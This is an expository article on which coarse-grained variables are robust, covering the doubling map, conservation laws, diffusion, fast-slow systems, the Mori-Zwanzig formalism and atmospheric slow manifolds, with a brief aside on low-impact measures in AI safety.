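# Which coarse-grained variables are robust: conserved quantities, slow modes, renormalization and closure

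## What makes a coarse-grained variable robust?

A coarse-grained variable describes a system with many parts while leaving out most of the detail. The pressure of a gas and the population of a city are examples. A litre of air holds more than 10^22 molecules, and nobody can follow their paths, but a handful of coarse-grained variables is enough to work out how the air will expand when someone opens a valve. Most quantities that one could compute from the molecules are useless for this. Physicists and mathematicians have several theories of what sets the useful, or robust, ones apart. Some look for quantities that never change or that change slowly. Others look for features that still matter at large scales, or for descriptions that give complete forecasts without any microscopic detail.

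### Microstates, macrovariables and information

A microstate, X, is the complete description of a system at one time. For a simple gas, it consists of the position and velocity of every atom. A macrovariable, Z = f(X), such as the total energy of the gas, is a quantity computed from the microstate that discards detail. The rule f, called the coarse-graining, divides all possible microstates into non-overlapping cells, each containing the microstates that share one value of Z. For example, the rule "odd or even" sorts the six faces of a die into two cells of three.

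By this definition, as Rosas (2025) points out in *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence*, a macrovariable cannot change unless the microstate does, but the microstate can change while the macrovariable stays the same. The definition does not guarantee that a macrovariable is useful. For example, the number of atoms whose speed, rounded to the nearest metre per second, is a prime number also qualifies.

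One system also has many coarse descriptions at once. In *What Is a Macrostate?*, Shalizi and Moore describe a hierarchy of them in physics. The variables of thermodynamics, which are system-wide totals and averages, are at the top. The local densities of hydrodynamics, which vary from place to place in a fluid, are below them, followed by counts of molecules by position and velocity. Physicists have well-tested theories at more than one of these levels, so the microscopic facts alone do not determine which one to use.

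Since nobody knows the exact microstate of a gas, most of the theory deals in a probability distribution over states, which assigns a probability to each possible state. For a fair die it gives each face 1/6. The entropy of a distribution measures how uncertain the state is, in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Entropy is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to find out the state. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a fair die has about 2.58 bits, and a coin with two heads has 0.

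Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X; Z) = H(X) − H(X | Z)

Here H(X | Z) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, once Z is known. Learning whether the die shows an odd or even number leaves three possible faces, or 1.58 bits of uncertainty. The mutual information between the face and "odd or even" is therefore 1 bit.

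A Markov process is one whose future depends only on its present state, not on its earlier history. A board game with dice is an example, because a piece's next move depends only on its square and the roll. Shalizi and Moore also describe a case that is not Markov, in which a particle moves at constant velocity and an observer records only its position. The present position is not enough to predict the next one, because the observer needs the last two positions to work out the velocity. Once the record includes velocity, the process is Markov. The particle's motion is the same in both cases, so whether a process is Markov can depend on which variables are recorded.

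### The doubling map

Even in a chaotic system, where discarded details can grow into large differences, some quantities don't show this growth. The doubling map is about the simplest system that shows both behaviors. Its state is a number x from 0 up to, but not including, 1. Each step doubles x and drops the whole-number part, written x → 2x mod 1. For example, starting at 0.3 gives 0.6, then 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8.

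The rule is easier to follow in binary. Doubling a binary number moves every digit one place to the left, and dropping the whole-number part deletes the digit that has just crossed the point. So 0.1011… becomes 0.011…, and each later step removes one more digit.

Suppose an instrument measures the starting value of x to 40 binary digits, with an error of at most 2^-40, or about one part in a trillion. Each step deletes one known digit and doubles the error. After 30 steps the error is about a thousandth. After 40 steps it is as wide as the whole interval, so the measurement no longer helps locate x. An instrument a thousand times more precise would delay this by only ten steps.

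This is sensitive dependence on initial conditions, the hallmark of chaos. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a podcast interview with an AI alignment researcher, Wentworth gives the example of billiard balls. Each collision roughly doubles the uncertainty about a ball's direction, so a nanometre's difference in a ball's starting position soon matters. Wentworth describes chaos as the state depending, over time, on less and less significant digits of the starting state, which is literally true of the doubling map.

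Now consider the average of x over a very long run. If the start has binary digits b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on, then after t steps

x = b₍t+1₎/2 + b₍t+2₎/4 + b₍t+3₎/8 + …

Over a long run, the digit in each of these places is one with the same frequency as in the whole expansion. Since the weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to one, the long-run average of x is the fraction of ones among the binary digits of the starting value.

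For almost every start that fraction is one half, because the digits of a randomly chosen number behave like fair coin flips. Exceptions include 0, which never moves, and 1/7, which cycles through 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, with an average of one third. Every stretch of the interval, however short, contains exceptions, but their total length is zero, so a random choice has zero probability of hitting one.

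The same rule produces a number that we can't forecast 40 steps ahead and an average that we can forecast without measuring anything. But the average is one half for almost every starting value, so learning it reveals nothing about which starting value occurred (the mutual information between the average and the starting value is zero).

### Four meanings of "robust"

People who call a macrovariable robust may have any of four properties in mind.

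- Persistence: the variable keeps its value, or nearly so, for a long time, like the temperature of tea in a good flask.
- Self-prediction: the variable's own past leaves little uncertainty about its future.
- Closure: the variable's past predicts its future as well as the full microscopic past does, so that an observer who could see every atom would forecast it no better.
- Insensitivity: a small change to the microstate makes little difference to the variable's value, or to the odds of its later values.

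These often go together, which makes them easy to confuse, but a few simple cases pull them apart.

| Variable | Persistence | Self-prediction | Closure | Insensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A constant, such as Z = 7 for every microstate | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The angle of the hand on a good clock | no | yes | yes | yes |
| The exact value of x in the doubling map | no | yes | yes | no |
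| A coin that someone tosses afresh at each step | no | no | yes | yes |
| The first binary digit of x in the doubling map | no | no | no | no |
| An alarm that sounds whenever x is below 2^-20 | nearly always | nearly always | no | no |

The clock hand is always moving, but it moves regularly. The exact value of x is trivially closed because it is the microstate, so no further detail could improve the forecast. Its future values can be predicted perfectly from all its digits, but a change in any digit eventually ruins the prediction.

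For a random start, the coin and the first digit of x both produce a string of independent fair flips, so no statistical test on the two strings could tell them apart. They differ in whether microscopic knowledge would improve a forecast. Nothing about the world at one step helps predict how the fresh coin will land at the next, so the coin is closed, even though every forecast of it is a guess. The first digit is not closed under the doubling map, because someone who knew x exactly could read off all the future digits, while the record of past digits would be no help. Closure is therefore a relation between two levels of description, and the macrovariable's own history is not enough to establish it. Rosas uses this kind of closure to define an emergent level of a system. The review *Emergence* (2025) gives fluid dynamics and equilibrium thermodynamics as examples.

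The alarm's failure is more worrying because an observer could easily mistake it for a very dependable variable. It sounds about once in a million steps, so a forecast of silence is nearly always right. But an observer who knew x could name the exact step of the next alarm, and changing one digit far down the expansion can set off an alarm or cancel one. Persistence and good self-prediction therefore don't prove closure. Only perfect self-prediction would guarantee it, since microscopic knowledge would then have no uncertainty left to remove.

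A constant passes every test of robustness but is useless. This problem also arises in practice. *Neural Coarse-Graining* (Guttenberg, Biehl and Kanai, 2016) describes a neural network that constructs a macrovariable from raw data and then learns to predict it. The easiest way for such a network to succeed is to map all the data to a single value, which makes its predictions perfect but uninformative. A very slow variable has nearly the same problem, because predicting it over a short interval is trivial.

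Their remedy starts from predictive information, which Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby, in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, define as the mutual information between the past and the future of a series:

I_pred = H(future) − H(future | past)

A constant scores zero because there was no uncertainty about its future to begin with. The fresh coin also scores zero, because its past removes none of the uncertainty. To score well, a variable has to take many different values and still follow from its own past. (The network's actual training objective is a modified version of this, adapted to what the network is able to predict.)

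Shalizi and Moore compare the predictability of the internal energy and the microstate for a cubic centimetre of argon at fixed temperature and pressure, where the energy is the only macrovariable that fluctuates. The energy has an entropy of 33.3 bits. Each millisecond adds 4.4 bits of new uncertainty, so the other 28.9 bits, or 87%, help predict the energy a millisecond later. The microstate contains about 6.6 × 10^20 bits, and they estimate that only half of these help predict the microstate a nanosecond later. The energy retains almost none of the microstate's information, but it is much easier to predict, even over a time step a million times longer.

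That result depends on the time step. In another of their examples, an observer measures the pressure and internal energy of a litre of gas once a year. Over a year, molecular motion mixes the possible states so thoroughly that the previous readings have no predictive value. So it makes little sense to call pressure or energy robust without specifying the period.

The question of which variables are robust arises in AI safety because of a proposal to penalise AI systems for changing the world, in the hope that a system with a badly chosen goal would then do little damage. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, point out that everything an agent does or does not do has a physical impact, and that the differences in how particles are arranged compound over time. A penalty on any change to the microstate would therefore fall on every possible action, harmless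 or not. In their example, it matters little if the atoms of the US president are slightly to the left of where they would otherwise be. The penalty therefore has to count only certain features and ignore the rest of the microstate. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, warn that chaos also affects large-scale features, which are the obvious candidates. Lifting a finger can alter the weather, and the weather can delay a conception by seconds and so change which child is born. They conclude that an impact measure, the number that scores how much an agent changes the world, should count only effects that the agent could predict to some degree.

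## What do conservation laws preserve?

A conserved quantity is a function of the microstate whose value never changes under the dynamics. It always has persistence, self-prediction and closure, because its present value determines all its future values. But a small outside disturbance may change it, and it may contain no information.

### Symmetry and conservation

Many conserved quantities come from symmetries, as Noether proved in *Invariant Variation Problems* (1918). A symmetry is a change that leaves the laws of motion unchanged, such as moving a whole experiment a metre to the left. According to *The Noether theorems in context* (2020), Noether also explained why physicists were having trouble interpreting conservation laws in general relativity.

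The theorem uses the Lagrangian, ℒ, which in simple mechanical systems is the kinetic energy minus the potential energy. Suppose that shifting each coordinate qᵢ by a small amount εKᵢ leaves ℒ unchanged. Then the quantity

Q = Σ (∂ℒ/∂q̇ᵢ) Kᵢ

stays constant, where q̇ᵢ is the rate of change of qᵢ.

For example, suppose two balls on a frictionless track are connected by a spring. The spring's energy depends only on the distance between the balls, so moving both the same distance in the same direction leaves ℒ unchanged, and K is 1 for each ball. The derivative ∂ℒ/∂q̇ is a ball's mass times its velocity, so Q = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂, the total momentum. Symmetry under rotation gives angular momentum in the same way, and a version of the theorem for shifts in time gives energy.

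If someone bolts one of the balls to the track, the position of the other starts to matter, and momentum is no longer constant. A gas in a fixed box also exchanges momentum with the walls, though it keeps its energy if the walls are rigid and insulating. The number of molecules stays constant simply because none leave or react.

### What survives mixing

The gas has only a few conserved quantities, and once it has mixed, almost nothing else about its starting state is useful for forecasting. *Understanding probability and irreversibility in the Mori-Zwanzig projection operator formalism* (te Vrugt, 2021) explains this with an analogy from the physicist Josiah Willard Gibbs. A drop of ink spreading through water stretches into finer and finer threads. The ink's volume never changes, but the water soon looks evenly blue to anyone who can't make out the threads. A cloud of possible microstates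 behaves like the ink. In a mixing system, it spreads evenly over all the microstates that share the same values of the conserved quantities, but no further.

te Vrugt also describes two observers, Alice and Bob, who disagree about where a gas started. Alice believes it was in the left half of a box, and Bob believes it was in the right half. After the gas has spread out, both make the same predictions for every macroscopic measurement. If they had disagreed about its energy instead, their predictions would still differ.

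A late measurement of limited precision can therefore reveal information about the initial state only through the conserved quantities. The Telephone Theorem, discussed later, generalizes this idea. The exact microstate still determines the whole past, since one could in principle run the motion backwards, but no realistic instrument could measure that microstate.

Functions of the conserved quantities survive too, such as the square of the energy, or whether the energy exceeds five joules. Dhar, Kundu and Saito (2020), in *Revisiting the Mazur bound and the Suzuki equality*, show why this matters in practice. They study an inequality, due to Mazur, for the long-run correlation C between the early and late values of a quantity A:

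C ≥ Σ ⟨A Jₖ⟩² / ⟨Jₖ²⟩

Here the Jₖ are uncorrelated conserved quantities, and the brackets are averages over the equilibrium distribution. Each conserved quantity that overlaps with A raises the guaranteed minimum. For a weight on an ideal spring, with A the fourth power of its displacement, the energy alone accounts for 75% of the lasting correlation, and adding the square of the energy accounts for the rest. The energy determines its square, but the formula counts the two separately because it only picks up linear relationships.

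Dhar and colleagues need one assumption, ergodicity, to turn the inequality into an equality. An ergodic system visits, over time, all the states that its conserved quantities allow, in the right proportions. If a conserved quantity is missing from the list, the calculation underestimates how much survives. This is a serious problem for integrable models, which have as many independent conserved quantities as moving parts and retain far more information about their starting state than a chaotic gas does.

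### Parity in two cellular automata

A quantity can also stay constant without storing anything. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with cellular automata, rows of cells that all update together by a fixed local rule. Each cell is 0 or 1, and the ends of the row join to form a ring. The macrovariable is the row's parity, which is whether the number of ones is odd or even.

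Under rule 150, each cell's new value is the remainder when the sum of its own value and its two neighbours' values is divided by two. For example, 10000 becomes 11001 and then 10110. Both later rows have three ones, so the parity is still odd. Parity is always conserved because each old cell contributes to exactly three new cells. The new total therefore differs from three times the old total by a multiple of two, and tripling a number never changes whether it is odd.

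Rule 60 adds each cell to just one neighbour, so 10000 becomes 11000. Each old cell contributes to two new cells, so the new row's total is even whatever the old row was.

| | Rule 150 | Rule 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Times each old cell counts | 3 | 2 |
| Parity after one step | same as at the start | always even |
| Information about a random start | 1 bit | 0 bits |

Parity is constant from the first step onward under both rules, and knowing every cell would not improve a forecast of it. But it carries information about the past only under rule 150. Under rule 60 it is like the constant Z = 7 from the earlier table, except that one has to know the rule to see why.

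Even the parity bit conserved by rule 150 is fragile. In a ring of a million cells, flipping any one of them changes the parity permanently, and an observer who has seen 999,999 cells of a random row still knows nothing about its parity. Doubling the energy of one molecule in a litre of air, by contrast, changes the total energy by less than one part in 10^22. The total is a sum of a vast number of small contributions, while parity records only whether a count is odd or even. A conserved quantity can therefore last forever in an isolated system and still be very sensitive to small outside disturbances.

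### From totals to local densities

Total energy is robust in both ways, but we can't learn much from it about a pan of water with one hot side. For that we need the energy density, the amount of energy near each point. Unlike the total, the density changes with time, but only when energy moves from one place to another, so it changes slowly.

Let q(x, t) be the density of a conserved quantity along a line, and let j be its current, the amount that passes a point per second. Whatever flows into a short stretch and doesn't flow out again must build up there. This gives the continuity equation:

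∂q/∂t = −∂j/∂x

The equation has two unknowns, so it can't predict anything until something else fixes the current. In the simplest case, the current runs from high density to low, in proportion to the slope:

j = −D ∂q/∂x

This is Fick's law, and D is the diffusion constant. Głódkowski (2026), in *Effective theories for many-body systems with nonuniform symmetries*, obtains it from the requirement that entropy never decreases, for disturbances that are small and vary gently in space. Putting the two equations together gives the diffusion equation:

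∂q/∂t = D ∂²q/∂x²

Now try a wavy disturbance of wavelength L and height a, so that q = q₀ + a sin(2πx/L). Taking the second derivative multiplies the wave by −(2π/L)², which leaves

da/dt = −D(2π/L)² a

The height therefore decays exponentially at the rate D(2π/L)². A disturbance with ten times the wavelength lasts a hundred times as long, because its slopes are a tenth as steep and the energy must travel ten times as far.

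For heat in still water, D is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ square metres per second. A temperature ripple with a wavelength of a millimetre fades to about a third of its height in 0.2 seconds. At ten centimetres it takes half an hour, and at a metre about two days. (In a real tank, convection would usually mix the water sooner.)

Głódkowski explains that a quantity that isn't conserved relaxes locally, in a time that doesn't depend on the wavelength of the disturbance. In ordinary air, the velocities of neighbouring molecules settle into their usual distribution after a few collisions, which takes less than a billionth of a second. At large enough scales, conserved densities always relax more slowly than quantities that aren't conserved.

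The long wavelengths also slow the decay of correlations at any single point. *Symmetries as Ground States of Local Superoperators* (2023) derives a 1/√t decay, in one dimension, for the correlation between early and late values of such a density. If the elapsed time grows a hundredfold, the correlation falls to a tenth of its previous value, whereas an exponential decay would leave almost nothing.

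### Why fluids need three densities

Three conserved quantities matter for the dynamics of a fluid such as water: the number of particles, momentum and energy. *On the Hydrodynamic Approximation of Quantum Integrable Models* (2025) stresses that a conserved quantity has to be a sum of local contributions to play this role. Many other conserved quantities have no local density, so they can't flow from one place to another. For example, the cellular automaton rule 150 conserves the parity of the number of ones on the whole ring, but not the number of ones in each region.

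Momentum has three components, so the three densities amount to five numbers at each point. Number density is equivalent to mass density if all the particles are alike. Everything else, such as pressure, quickly takes the value that these five numbers determine. *Nonlinear projection for ballistic correlation functions* (2025) traces this principle to Mori and Zwanzig: at large scales of space and time, any observable reduces to a function of the conserved densities. This closes the equations. The momentum current depends on the pressure, but the pressure follows from the densities, so the densities at one time are enough to predict the densities later.

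Conserved densities can travel as well as spread out, as when mass and momentum together produce sound. In turbulent flow the densities are still the right variables, but the equations for smoothed versions of them are not closed, because small eddies affect large ones. Te Vrugt points out that engineers simulate only the large eddies because their computers can't handle the rest, and that they have to add a model of the small ones.

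### Deriving fluid behaviour from particles

The argument so far assumes that molecular chaos washes out everything except the conserved densities. Proving this is hard, but there has been a lot of progress since 2025.

The biggest result is for gases. In 1900 David Hilbert asked for a mathematical derivation of the laws of fluids from the motion of atoms. *Hilbert's sixth problem* (Deng, Hani and Ma, 2025) derives them for hard spheres that obey Newton's laws and collide without losing energy.

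1. The number of spheres grows without limit while their diameter shrinks, in such a way that the collision rate stays the same. This yields Boltzmann's equation, which tracks how many particles have each position and velocity.
2. The collision rate then goes to infinity. Collisions push the velocities at each place towards a bell-shaped distribution, and the local density, average velocity and temperature are enough to specify it completely.

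The result is the standard equations of fluid motion, for both compressible and incompressible flow. But the first step makes the gas more and more dilute, so the theorem doesn't apply to water. It also assumes that the particles start in a random state and are nearly independent of each other.

Morrey's older and more direct route begins with particles that exert short-range forces on each other. *Morrey's Derivation of Hydrodynamics from Statistical Mechanics* (2026) examines where it falls short of a rigorous proof and reduces the difficulties to a definite set of open problems. The derivation of Fourier's law, the heat version of Fick's law, is also unfinished for solids. *A review on the kinetic theory of oscillator chains* (Germain, La and Menegaki, 2026) discusses this derivation and ends with many open questions.

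Simpler microscopic models allow more progress. *Circuits as a simple platform for the emergence of hydrodynamics* (Kim, Hübner and colleagues, 2025) uses a ring of sites that each hold a 0, 1 or 2. A fixed, reversible rule replaces each neighbouring pair of digits with another pair, alternating between two ways of pairing up the sites. Only the starting state is random. Circuits with no conserved quantity relax to a featureless random state and have no large-scale dynamics.

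In their main example, they find a single conserved quantity, the number of 1s at even-numbered positions minus the number of 0s at odd-numbered positions. This variable isn't obvious from looking at the ring. To check that they hadn't missed another, they ran the circuit from many random starts, let it settle, and plotted two arbitrary averages against each other. The runs traced a curve, as they should with one conserved quantity. With none, they should all have landed on one point, and with two they should have filled an area.

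Kim and colleagues derived an equation for the density of that one quantity and tested it on a ring of three million sites over 24 million steps. Averages over blocks of 30,000 sites matched the prediction closely, including the sudden jumps, or shocks, that form when faster regions catch up with slower ones. This is good evidence that a deterministic, chaotic system can have a large-scale law in one variable.

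It also shows that the factor of a hundred isn't universal. Small disturbances in this circuit spread over a distance proportional to t^(2/3), compared with t^(1/2) for diffusion, so a disturbance ten times wider lasts only about 32 times longer. Głódkowski describes systems where spreading is slower than diffusion because they conserve both their total charge and the charge's average position. A charge in such a system can't move unless another one moves to compensate.

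All these derivations depend on having the full list of conserved quantities. Kim and colleagues could test numerically whether their list was complete, but for most systems completeness is an assumption. For example, *Application of the theory of C∗-algebras to the emergence of hydrodynamics* (2026) assumes that magnetisation is the only conserved quantity in the quantum system it studies, because nobody knows how to prove that such a system is chaotic.

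### Slow variables that are not conserved

Variables can also be slow because of a broken symmetry. A liquid is the same on average at every point. When it freezes, its atoms settle into a lattice at particular positions, which breaks that symmetry, although the laws of motion would have allowed the same lattice slightly to one side. Sliding the whole lattice takes no energy, because every position is equally good. Sliding it by an amount that varies gradually from place to place takes very little, because neighbouring atoms still move almost together. The longer the wavelength of this variation, the weaker the force that pulls the atoms back, and the slower the motion.

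These displacements aren't conserved. They oscillate as sound waves in the solid, with a period proportional to the wavelength. But a theory of how a crystal bends and stretches must include them, and te Vrugt lists them with the densities of mass and momentum as the theory's slow variables. A lattice also picks out particular directions, but Głódkowski notes that this doesn't produce a further set of slow rotations. A small rotation of one region is already a pattern of displacements.

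An adiabatic invariant is a quantity that stays nearly constant while conditions change slowly compared with the system's own motion. The standard example is a pendulum whose string someone gradually pulls up through a hole in the ceiling. The pull does work on the pendulum, so its energy isn't conserved, and its frequency rises as the string shortens. But for small swings, the ratio of the swing's energy to its frequency hardly changes. Shortening the string to a quarter of its length doubles the frequency, so it also doubles the swing's energy.

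This works only if the shortening takes many swings. If someone yanks the string up in a fraction of a swing, the ratio can rise or fall, depending on where the pendulum is in its swing.

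## When do slow variables govern themselves?

A slow variable can still be hard to forecast, because fast variables may affect it. A set of variables is autonomous if its present values determine how it will change next. This is stricter than closure, which lets a forecaster use the variables' whole past. Autonomy usually comes from a wide gap between time scales. If the fast variables settle almost at once into a state that the slow ones determine, a forecaster doesn't need to track the fast ones separately.

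### Fast-slow systems

The standard model has a slow variable x and a fast variable y, each of which may stand for many numbers:

dx/dt = F(x, y)

ε dy/dt = G(x, y)

Here ε is a small positive number, roughly the ratio of the fast time scale to the slow one. Enzyme reactions are a classic example of this separation of time scales, because the enzyme's concentration settles much faster than those of the other reactants (Jardón-Kojakhmetov and Kuehn, 2019, *A survey on the blow-up method for fast-slow systems*).

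If ε were zero, the second equation would reduce to G(x, y) = 0, so y would always sit at a resting point for the current x. Mathematicians call the set of these resting points the critical manifold. For a real system ε isn't zero, and the mathematician Neil Fenichel proved in 1979 that something close to the critical manifold survives, under four conditions:

- F and G are smooth.
- The piece of the critical manifold in question is compact, meaning that it is bounded and includes its edges.
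- The piece is normally hyperbolic. If someone holds x fixed and nudges y away from its resting point, the nudge shrinks or grows exponentially in every direction. It can't just persist or oscillate forever.
- ε is small enough. (How small depends on the system.)

A slow manifold then exists within a distance of order ε of the original piece. Trajectories can enter or leave this surface only at its edges, and the motion along it approaches the ε = 0 description as ε shrinks. If nudges off the surface shrink in every direction, nearby trajectories collapse onto it. According to *Emergent Higher-Order Structure from Fast Adaptive Networks* (2026), they come within a distance of order ε in a time of order ε|log ε|.

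The slow manifold usually isn't unique, but Jardón-Kojakhmetov and Kuehn note that, away from the edges, the candidates differ only by about e^(−C/ε) for some constant C. With C = 1 and ε = 0.01, that is less than 10^-43, so the choice between them rarely matters.

### A worked example

In the system dx/dt = −y and ε dy/dt = x − y, with ε = 0.01, y moves quickly towards x when x is held fixed, so the critical manifold is the line y = x. Substituting y = x into the first equation gives dx/dt = −x, an approximate law for the slow variable x.

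To find the exact slow manifold, try a line y = mx. On this line dx/dt = −mx, so dy/dt = −m²x. The second equation then becomes −εm²x = x − mx, or

εm² − m + 1 = 0

The solutions are m ≈ 1.0102 and m ≈ 98.99. On each line x decays at rate m, so the slow manifold is the line with the smaller m, y ≈ 1.0102x. There the rate of change of x depends only on x, with dx/dt ≈ −1.0102x, so the rough law was wrong by about 1%.

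Any other starting point gives a combination of the two solutions. Suppose that x = 1 and y = 5, which is far from the slow manifold. By time 0.1 the fast part has shrunk by a factor of about 20,000, while the slow part has lost only a tenth of its size. From then on the system behaves almost exactly as if it had started on the slow manifold at x = 0.959. Someone who knew only that x started at 1, and assumed that y started on the slow manifold, would overestimate x by about 4%, and this percentage error would persist after the fast part had decayed.

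In this example, "small enough" means that ε is at most 1/4, because the equation for m has no real solutions above that value. As ε approaches 1/4, both decay rates approach 2. Above 1/4, x and y spiral in together, and there is no line on which one determines the other.

### Slaving, and where it fails

The physicist Hermann Haken proposed the same basic idea earlier in the 1970s as the "slaving principle", describing fast variables as slaved to slow ones. For example, near the threshold at which a laser switches on, the strength of the light field changes slowly, and the atoms adjust to it almost at once. Fenichel's theorem gives exact conditions under which the principle holds, and the principle can fail when those conditions aren't met.

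One kind of failure occurs at a fold. Suppose the fast equation is ε dy/dt = y − y³ − x, while x drifts slowly up and down. At x = 0, y has two stable resting points, 1 and −1. If y starts at the upper one and x rises, y changes smoothly until x reaches about 0.385, where the upper branch ends and normal hyperbolicity fails. Then y drops suddenly to the lower branch. When x comes back down, y stays on the lower branch until x reaches about −0.385.

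So at x = 0 the slow variable x doesn't determine the fast variable y, because y also depends on the direction from which x arrived. Shalizi and Moore point out that a magnet's response to a field likewise depends on the fields it experienced earlier, but that this dependence on history disappears if the description includes the magnetisation as well as the present field. In the example, adding one bit to record which branch y is on would also remove the dependence on history.

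Fast variables may also never settle. Tan, Acharya and Dayal (2012), in *Coarse Variables of Autonomous ODE Systems and Their Evolution*, simulated a system whose fast part circles its resting point forever. The average of the fast motion still followed the curve of resting points closely. In a second system, with chaotic fast motion, slow equations based on the resting points gave the wrong averages unless the simulation started from the correct average values.

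Averages need care when the slow law isn't linear. A fast variable that flips between −1 and 1 has an average of zero, but its square is always 1. If the slow law depends on the square, putting in the variable's average gives the wrong answer. Tan and colleagues got good results by averaging the square itself over the fast motion.

### What happens to the variables left out?

In the worked example, one can eliminate y without any approximation. Solving the second equation for y and substituting the result into the first gives

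dx/dt = −(1/ε) ∫₀ᵗ e^(−s/ε) x(t − s) ds − e^(−t/ε) y(0)

The equation now contains only x and the starting value of y, but it also depends on earlier values of x. The integral is a weighted average of those values, with weights that fall by a factor of about 2.7 for every 0.01 units of time further back. The last term is the effect of y's starting value, which someone who watches only x doesn't know.

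Because x hardly changes in 0.01 units of time, x(t − s) is almost equal to x(t) wherever the weight is large. Once the first moments have passed, replacing x(t − s) with x(t) turns the integral into a multiple of x and gives dx/dt ≈ −x. Allowing for the slight drift of x improves this to dx/dt ≈ −1.01x. The approximation can ignore the memory term's dependence on the past, but it must keep the term itself, because all of the decay comes from it.

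The Mori-Zwanzig formalism, named after the physicists Hajime Mori and Robert Zwanzig, does the same for any system and any choice of variables. te Vrugt describes the method, which in outline has three steps:

1. Treat every function of the microstate as a vector in a very large space. The chosen variables span a small part of it.
2. Split the rate of change of each chosen variable into a part that lies within this small space and a remainder. This split is the projection, and it resembles splitting an arrow into its shadow on the floor and its height.
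3. Follow the remainder forward in time. Some of it later feeds back into the chosen variables, by an amount that depends on their earlier values.

The average a(t) of a chosen variable then obeys

da/dt = v(t) + ∫₀ᵗ K(t, u) du + f(t)

The self-driven term, v, depends on the present values of the chosen variables. The memory term, K, is added up over all earlier times u. The noise term, f, comes from microscopic details of the starting state that the chosen variables do not include.

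te Vrugt needs two assumptions to turn this into an autonomous law. The chosen variables must change slowly compared with everything else, so that the memory fades before they have moved much. The starting distribution must also contain no hidden detail beyond what the chosen variables specify, which removes f. The memory then reduces to a form of friction or diffusion that depends only on the present. This step also introduces a direction of time. The exact equation comes from reversible laws, but under the approximate one entropy never falls.

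The exact equation holds for good and bad choices of variables alike, so being able to write it down is no evidence that a choice is good. A better test is how long the memory lasts. Consider a weight on a frictionless spring, and suppose that an observer records only its position x. Eliminating the velocity gives

dx/dt = v(0) − ω² ∫₀ᵗ x(u) du

where v(0) is the starting velocity and ω sets the frequency of the oscillation. Every past position counts equally, however long ago it was, so no approximation can remove the memory. As with the particle at constant velocity described earlier, recording velocity as well removes the memory. The law becomes dx/dt = v and dv/dt = −ω²x.

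### Adding variables until the memory disappears

People often start with the variables they care about and find that these aren't autonomous. Acharya (2007), in *On the choice of coarse variables for dynamics*, points out that a badly chosen set appears to behave randomly and lose energy, even if the underlying system does neither. He proposes keeping the original variables and adding others until the enlarged set evolves on its own.

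A geometric test shows when more variables are needed. The path of a deterministic autonomous system can't cross itself, because the state at the crossing would have two different futures. Tan and colleagues illustrate this with the three-variable chaotic system that Edward Lorenz published in 1963. When they drop one variable and plot the other two, the path crosses itself repeatedly, so the present values of those two don't determine their future.

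Acharya adds earlier values of the chosen variables, such as those from one and two seconds ago, until the crossings disappear. A theorem by Floris Takens justifies this. If a system's state moves on an m-dimensional surface, then 2m + 1 successive values of almost any smooth measurement are enough to reconstruct the state.

This would be hopeless for a gas, since m is larger than 10^22 and the coarse description would be bigger than the microstate. Acharya therefore starts with averages over time. Averaging smooths out most of the microscopic motion, so an average may need far fewer delayed copies than Takens's theorem suggests. This is plausible, since macroscopic physics would hardly be possible otherwise, but Acharya argues for it only informally.

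Slowness can also be partly a product of averaging, since averaging over a longer period makes almost any quantity change more slowly. Tan and colleagues averaged one variable of a modified Lorenz system over about a thousand times its shortest natural period, and the averages followed similar paths from very different starting points. They warn, however, that averages can still depend on history.

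One could instead search directly for a function Z of the microstate that obeys a law of its own, dZ/dt = φ(Z). Acharya shows that the resulting equation for Z has solutions for a wide range of laws φ, so the requirement is far too weak to single out a variable. In the worked example, the distance from the slow manifold, w = y − 1.0102x, meets this requirement because it obeys dw/dt = −98.99w exactly, regardless of x. But w is close to zero almost immediately and gives no information about what happens afterwards. Acharya concludes that the search needs physical guidance.

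Tan and colleagues tried this search numerically on the Lorenz system and on a pair of coupled oscillators. They compared trajectories that started from different microstates but with the same value and rate of change of Z. In the Lorenz system, the microscopic paths differed by 0.74 on their measure of relative difference, and the values of Z differed by 0.13. For the oscillators, the figures were 1.13 and 0.25. The new variables were much less sensitive to microscopic detail, but they weren't autonomous. Pushing them towards a constant could also make them smoother, but would make them useless. Tan and colleagues described how to construct autonomous coarse variables as an open question.

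### Does the atmosphere have a slow manifold?

Slow manifolds are useful in weather forecasting. The atmosphere supports Rossby waves, which have periods of days and shape the weather, and gravity waves, which have periods of hours. Measurements of wind and pressure are never perfectly consistent with each other, so a computer model that starts from the raw measurements produces large, spurious gravity waves. Cox and Roberts (2003), in *Initialization and the quasi-geostrophic slow manifold*, explain that moving the measured state onto a slow manifold removes these waves from the start of the forecast.

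In 1980 Lorenz and another meteorologist, Cecil Leith, proposed that such a manifold, free of fast oscillations, might exist. Lorenz later studied the idea with a model of the atmosphere that had only five equations, three for Rossby waves and two for a gravity wave. According to *The Slow Invariant Manifold of the Lorenz-Krishnamurthy Model* (2018), Lorenz and Krishnamurthy identified a trajectory that would have to lie on the slow manifold if one existed, followed it by computer, and found that fast oscillations eventually appeared. They concluded that the model had no slow manifold.

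Several replies between 1991 and 1996 argued that the model does have a slow manifold. In *Existence of a slow manifold in a model system of equations* (1991), Jacobs proved that the equations have a slow manifold free of gravity waves. But the proof relies on the Hartman-Grobman theorem, which describes motion near an equilibrium. A slow manifold can exist there even if oscillations appear further along the same trajectories, so the proof is compatible with the earlier result.

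Fenichel's theorem doesn't settle the matter, as Vanneste explains in *Asymptotics of a Slow Manifold* (2008) using a version of the model without friction. Its gravity wave has two components, p and r, which obey

ε dp/dt = −r

ε dr/dt = p + buv

where u and v are the sizes of two Rossby waves and b is the strength of the coupling. If u and v stay fixed, p and r behave like a weight on a frictionless spring and oscillate forever around p = −buv and r = 0. A nudge neither shrinks nor grows, so the system isn't normally hyperbolic.

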